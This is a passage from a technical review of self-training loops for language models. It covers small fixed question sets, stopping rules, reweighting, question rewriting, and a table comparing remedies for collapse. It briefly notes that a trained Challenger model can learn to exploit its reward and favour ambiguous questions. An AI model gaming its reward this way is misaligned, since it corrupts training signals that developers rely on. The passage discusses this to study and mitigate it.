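A model can sometimes train safely on its own votes if it sees only a small, fixed set of questions. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, each for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Repeating the 32-problem and 512-problem runs with different random seeds gave the same results. They didn't test any size between 128 and 512, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range.

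Smaller training sets were safer even though they involved more repetition. In 600 steps, the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set but only about once in the largest. He and colleagues suggest that a small set causes local memorization, while a large one changes the model's general behaviour. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This supports their explanation, though the difference is modest.

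Another likely reason is that training on a small set nearly stops by itself. With 32 problems, the model soon gave the same answer every time to almost every problem, and when all the answers match, the update has nothing to reinforce. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still differ.

This makes small sets useful for adapting a model to a particular task. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC without the answers, accuracy rose and then stayed stable, and the model also improved on the 2024 AIME. The method limits damage by limiting training, so it can't support open-ended improvement. Adding a Challenger removes this protection, because it supplies new questions on which the Solver's answers disagree.

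### Stopping early and favouring new material

Stopping a run early limits the damage from decline but doesn't prevent it. Wang and colleagues did six runs of fifteen rounds each. Stopping each run once the learnable information gain had stayed low for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.32, about 7 points higher than after round 15.

Ordinary early stopping, based on accuracy on held-out problems, did about 0.7 points better on average than the gain-based rule, matching it on one run and beating it on the other five. But it requires problems with known answers, while the gain-based rule needs only the text that the loop produces. A user who has even a small set of reliable test problems should probably use them.

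Wang and colleagues combine their stopping rule with reweighting in a method called ATRI. Within each round, the method gives more weight to text that the previous round's data did not predict well:

weight = surprise of this text − average surprise in the previous round

Negative weights become zero. If the previous round averaged 2 bits per token, a question with 2.5 bits gets a weight of 0.5, while one with 1.8 bits has no effect on training. The same rule applies to answers, where it resembles EVOL-RL's preference for unusual reasoning, except that it compares an answer with the previous round instead of with other answers to the same question.

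The table shows the average mathematics score of the 4B model with each part of the method switched on or off.

| Version | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 50.18 |
| Reweighting only | 51.27 |
| Stopping only | 52.49 |
| Both | 53.55 |
| Both, followed by outside questions | 55.67 |

Stopping contributes more than reweighting. But the version with neither, which follows R-Zero's basic design, already scores above R-Zero's 48.94, so some of ATRI's advantage over R-Zero must come from other differences in training.

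The last row is more relevant to lasting improvement. After the loop stopped, the researchers continued training on questions from public mathematics collections, choosing ones that differed from the previous round's data and resembled those the model was getting wrong. They discarded the published solutions and had the model write and grade its own, as before. Training on the new questions raised the score by 2.12 points.

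Like RemoteZero's results, this result suggests that a stalled loop can run short of useful questions before the model reaches the limit of what it can learn. But the experiment doesn't show how long the new improvement would last, and majority votes can still assign wrong answers to the new questions.

### Leaving the Challenger untrained

In the Lean experiments, a frozen Challenger's questions soon became too easy for the Solver. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem by repeatedly rewriting the questions and selecting among them.

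In each round, a frozen copy of the original model writes 2,000 questions. It then rewrites them in up to five passes, making one structural change at a time, such as generalizing a problem, adding a condition, swapping what is given and what is asked, or asking for a different quantity. The current Solver answers each rewritten question nine times, and the software scores the question using R-Zero's difficulty formula, with a penalty for repetition.

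The software always accepts a rewrite that improves the score. If the score falls by d, it accepts the rewrite with probability e^(−d/0.1). Suppose five of nine answers to the old question agree, and six of nine answers to the new one agree. Ignoring repetition, the score falls from 0.89 to 0.67, so the software accepts the rewrite about 11% of the time. Accepting some lower-scoring rewrites helps the search avoid getting stuck.

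The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests. "No rewriting" means that the frozen model's original questions go straight to the Solver.

| Model | Method | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No rewriting | 43.63 | 45.49 | 47.73 | 45.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | R-Zero | 43.63 | 46.46 | 48.13 | 45.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | Direct Self-Evolving Optimization | 43.63 | 45.09 | 47.71 | 47.57 |
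| Qwen3-8B | No rewriting | 44.13 | 51.91 | 50.64 | 51.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | R-Zero | 44.13 | 51.96 | 51.70 | 52.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct Self-Evolving Optimization | 44.13 | 52.01 | 53.39 | 53.60 |

The method took 52% to 61% less time than R-Zero and had the highest score after three rounds at both model sizes. On the 4B model, though, R-Zero's second-round version scored highest overall, so stopping R-Zero then would have given a slightly better result. Perhaps most strikingly, the Solver with no rewriting was only 0.25 points behind R-Zero on the 4B model and 1.1 behind on the 8B after three rounds.

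The question-writer is frozen, so it can't learn to exploit the reward, but selection can still favour ambiguous questions, as R-Zero's reward does. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this, and their final filter checks a question's format but not whether it has a valid answer. The method also keeps no record of earlier rounds, so it can repeat questions.

Labels still come from majority votes. For an idealized version of the method, Deng and colleagues prove that training moves the accuracy of single answers toward that of the original model's majority votes. They note that the result doesn't cover answers the original model couldn't produce, so the guarantee covers only sharpening, where the model more consistently gives answers it could already produce.

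Because the question-writer needs no training, it can be a closed commercial model. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote the questions for the 4B Solver, the third-round average rose from 47.57 to 49.60. Nearly all of that difference amounts to four more correct answers on the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems. The result shows that an outside question-writer can work, but it is weak evidence that an outside one works better.

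### How the remedies compare

Ring-Zero and the Lean experiment with the Guide were the two longest runs that kept improving. Both had outside questions and an outside standard for judging answers. Reliable grading alone is not enough, since Wang and colleagues' vanilla loop had it and still declined.

The table lists each remedy with the longest run described for it. Steps, rounds and generations involve different amounts of training, so the run lengths aren't directly comparable.

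| Remedy | Outside input | Failure addressed | Longest run tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Few | About 2,320 or 11,600 questions with answers | Narrowing questions and, in part, wrong labels | 100 Solver steps |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | Wrong labels and repetitive questions | Only final scores compared |
| Absolute Zero | Python | Wrong labels | 15 rounds, possibly without Python |
| Proof checker with the Guide | Lean, 3,323 theorems and human-written standards | Wrong labels and useless questions | 200 rounds |
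| Self-checking on Countdown | 4,000 puzzles | Confidence in wrong answers | More than 200 steps |
| Reference answers, as in Ring-Zero | Questions and true answers | Wrong labels | 3,600 first-stage steps at a trillion parameters |
| Small fixed question set | Up to 128 questions without answers | Collapse under majority voting | 600 steps |
| Early stopping on held-out problems | Test problems with answers | Training past the peak | Six runs of 15 rounds |
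| Stopping by information gain | None | Training past the peak | Six runs of 15 rounds |
| Direct Self-Evolving Optimization | None in the basic version | A Challenger that learns to exploit its reward | 3 rounds |
| R-Diverse | Models that compare questions | Repetitive questions | 15 rounds |
| EVOL-RL | Questions and a model that compares reasoning | Loss of variety in answers | 180 steps |
| Keeping real data | The original data | Loss of rare cases | 50 generations |
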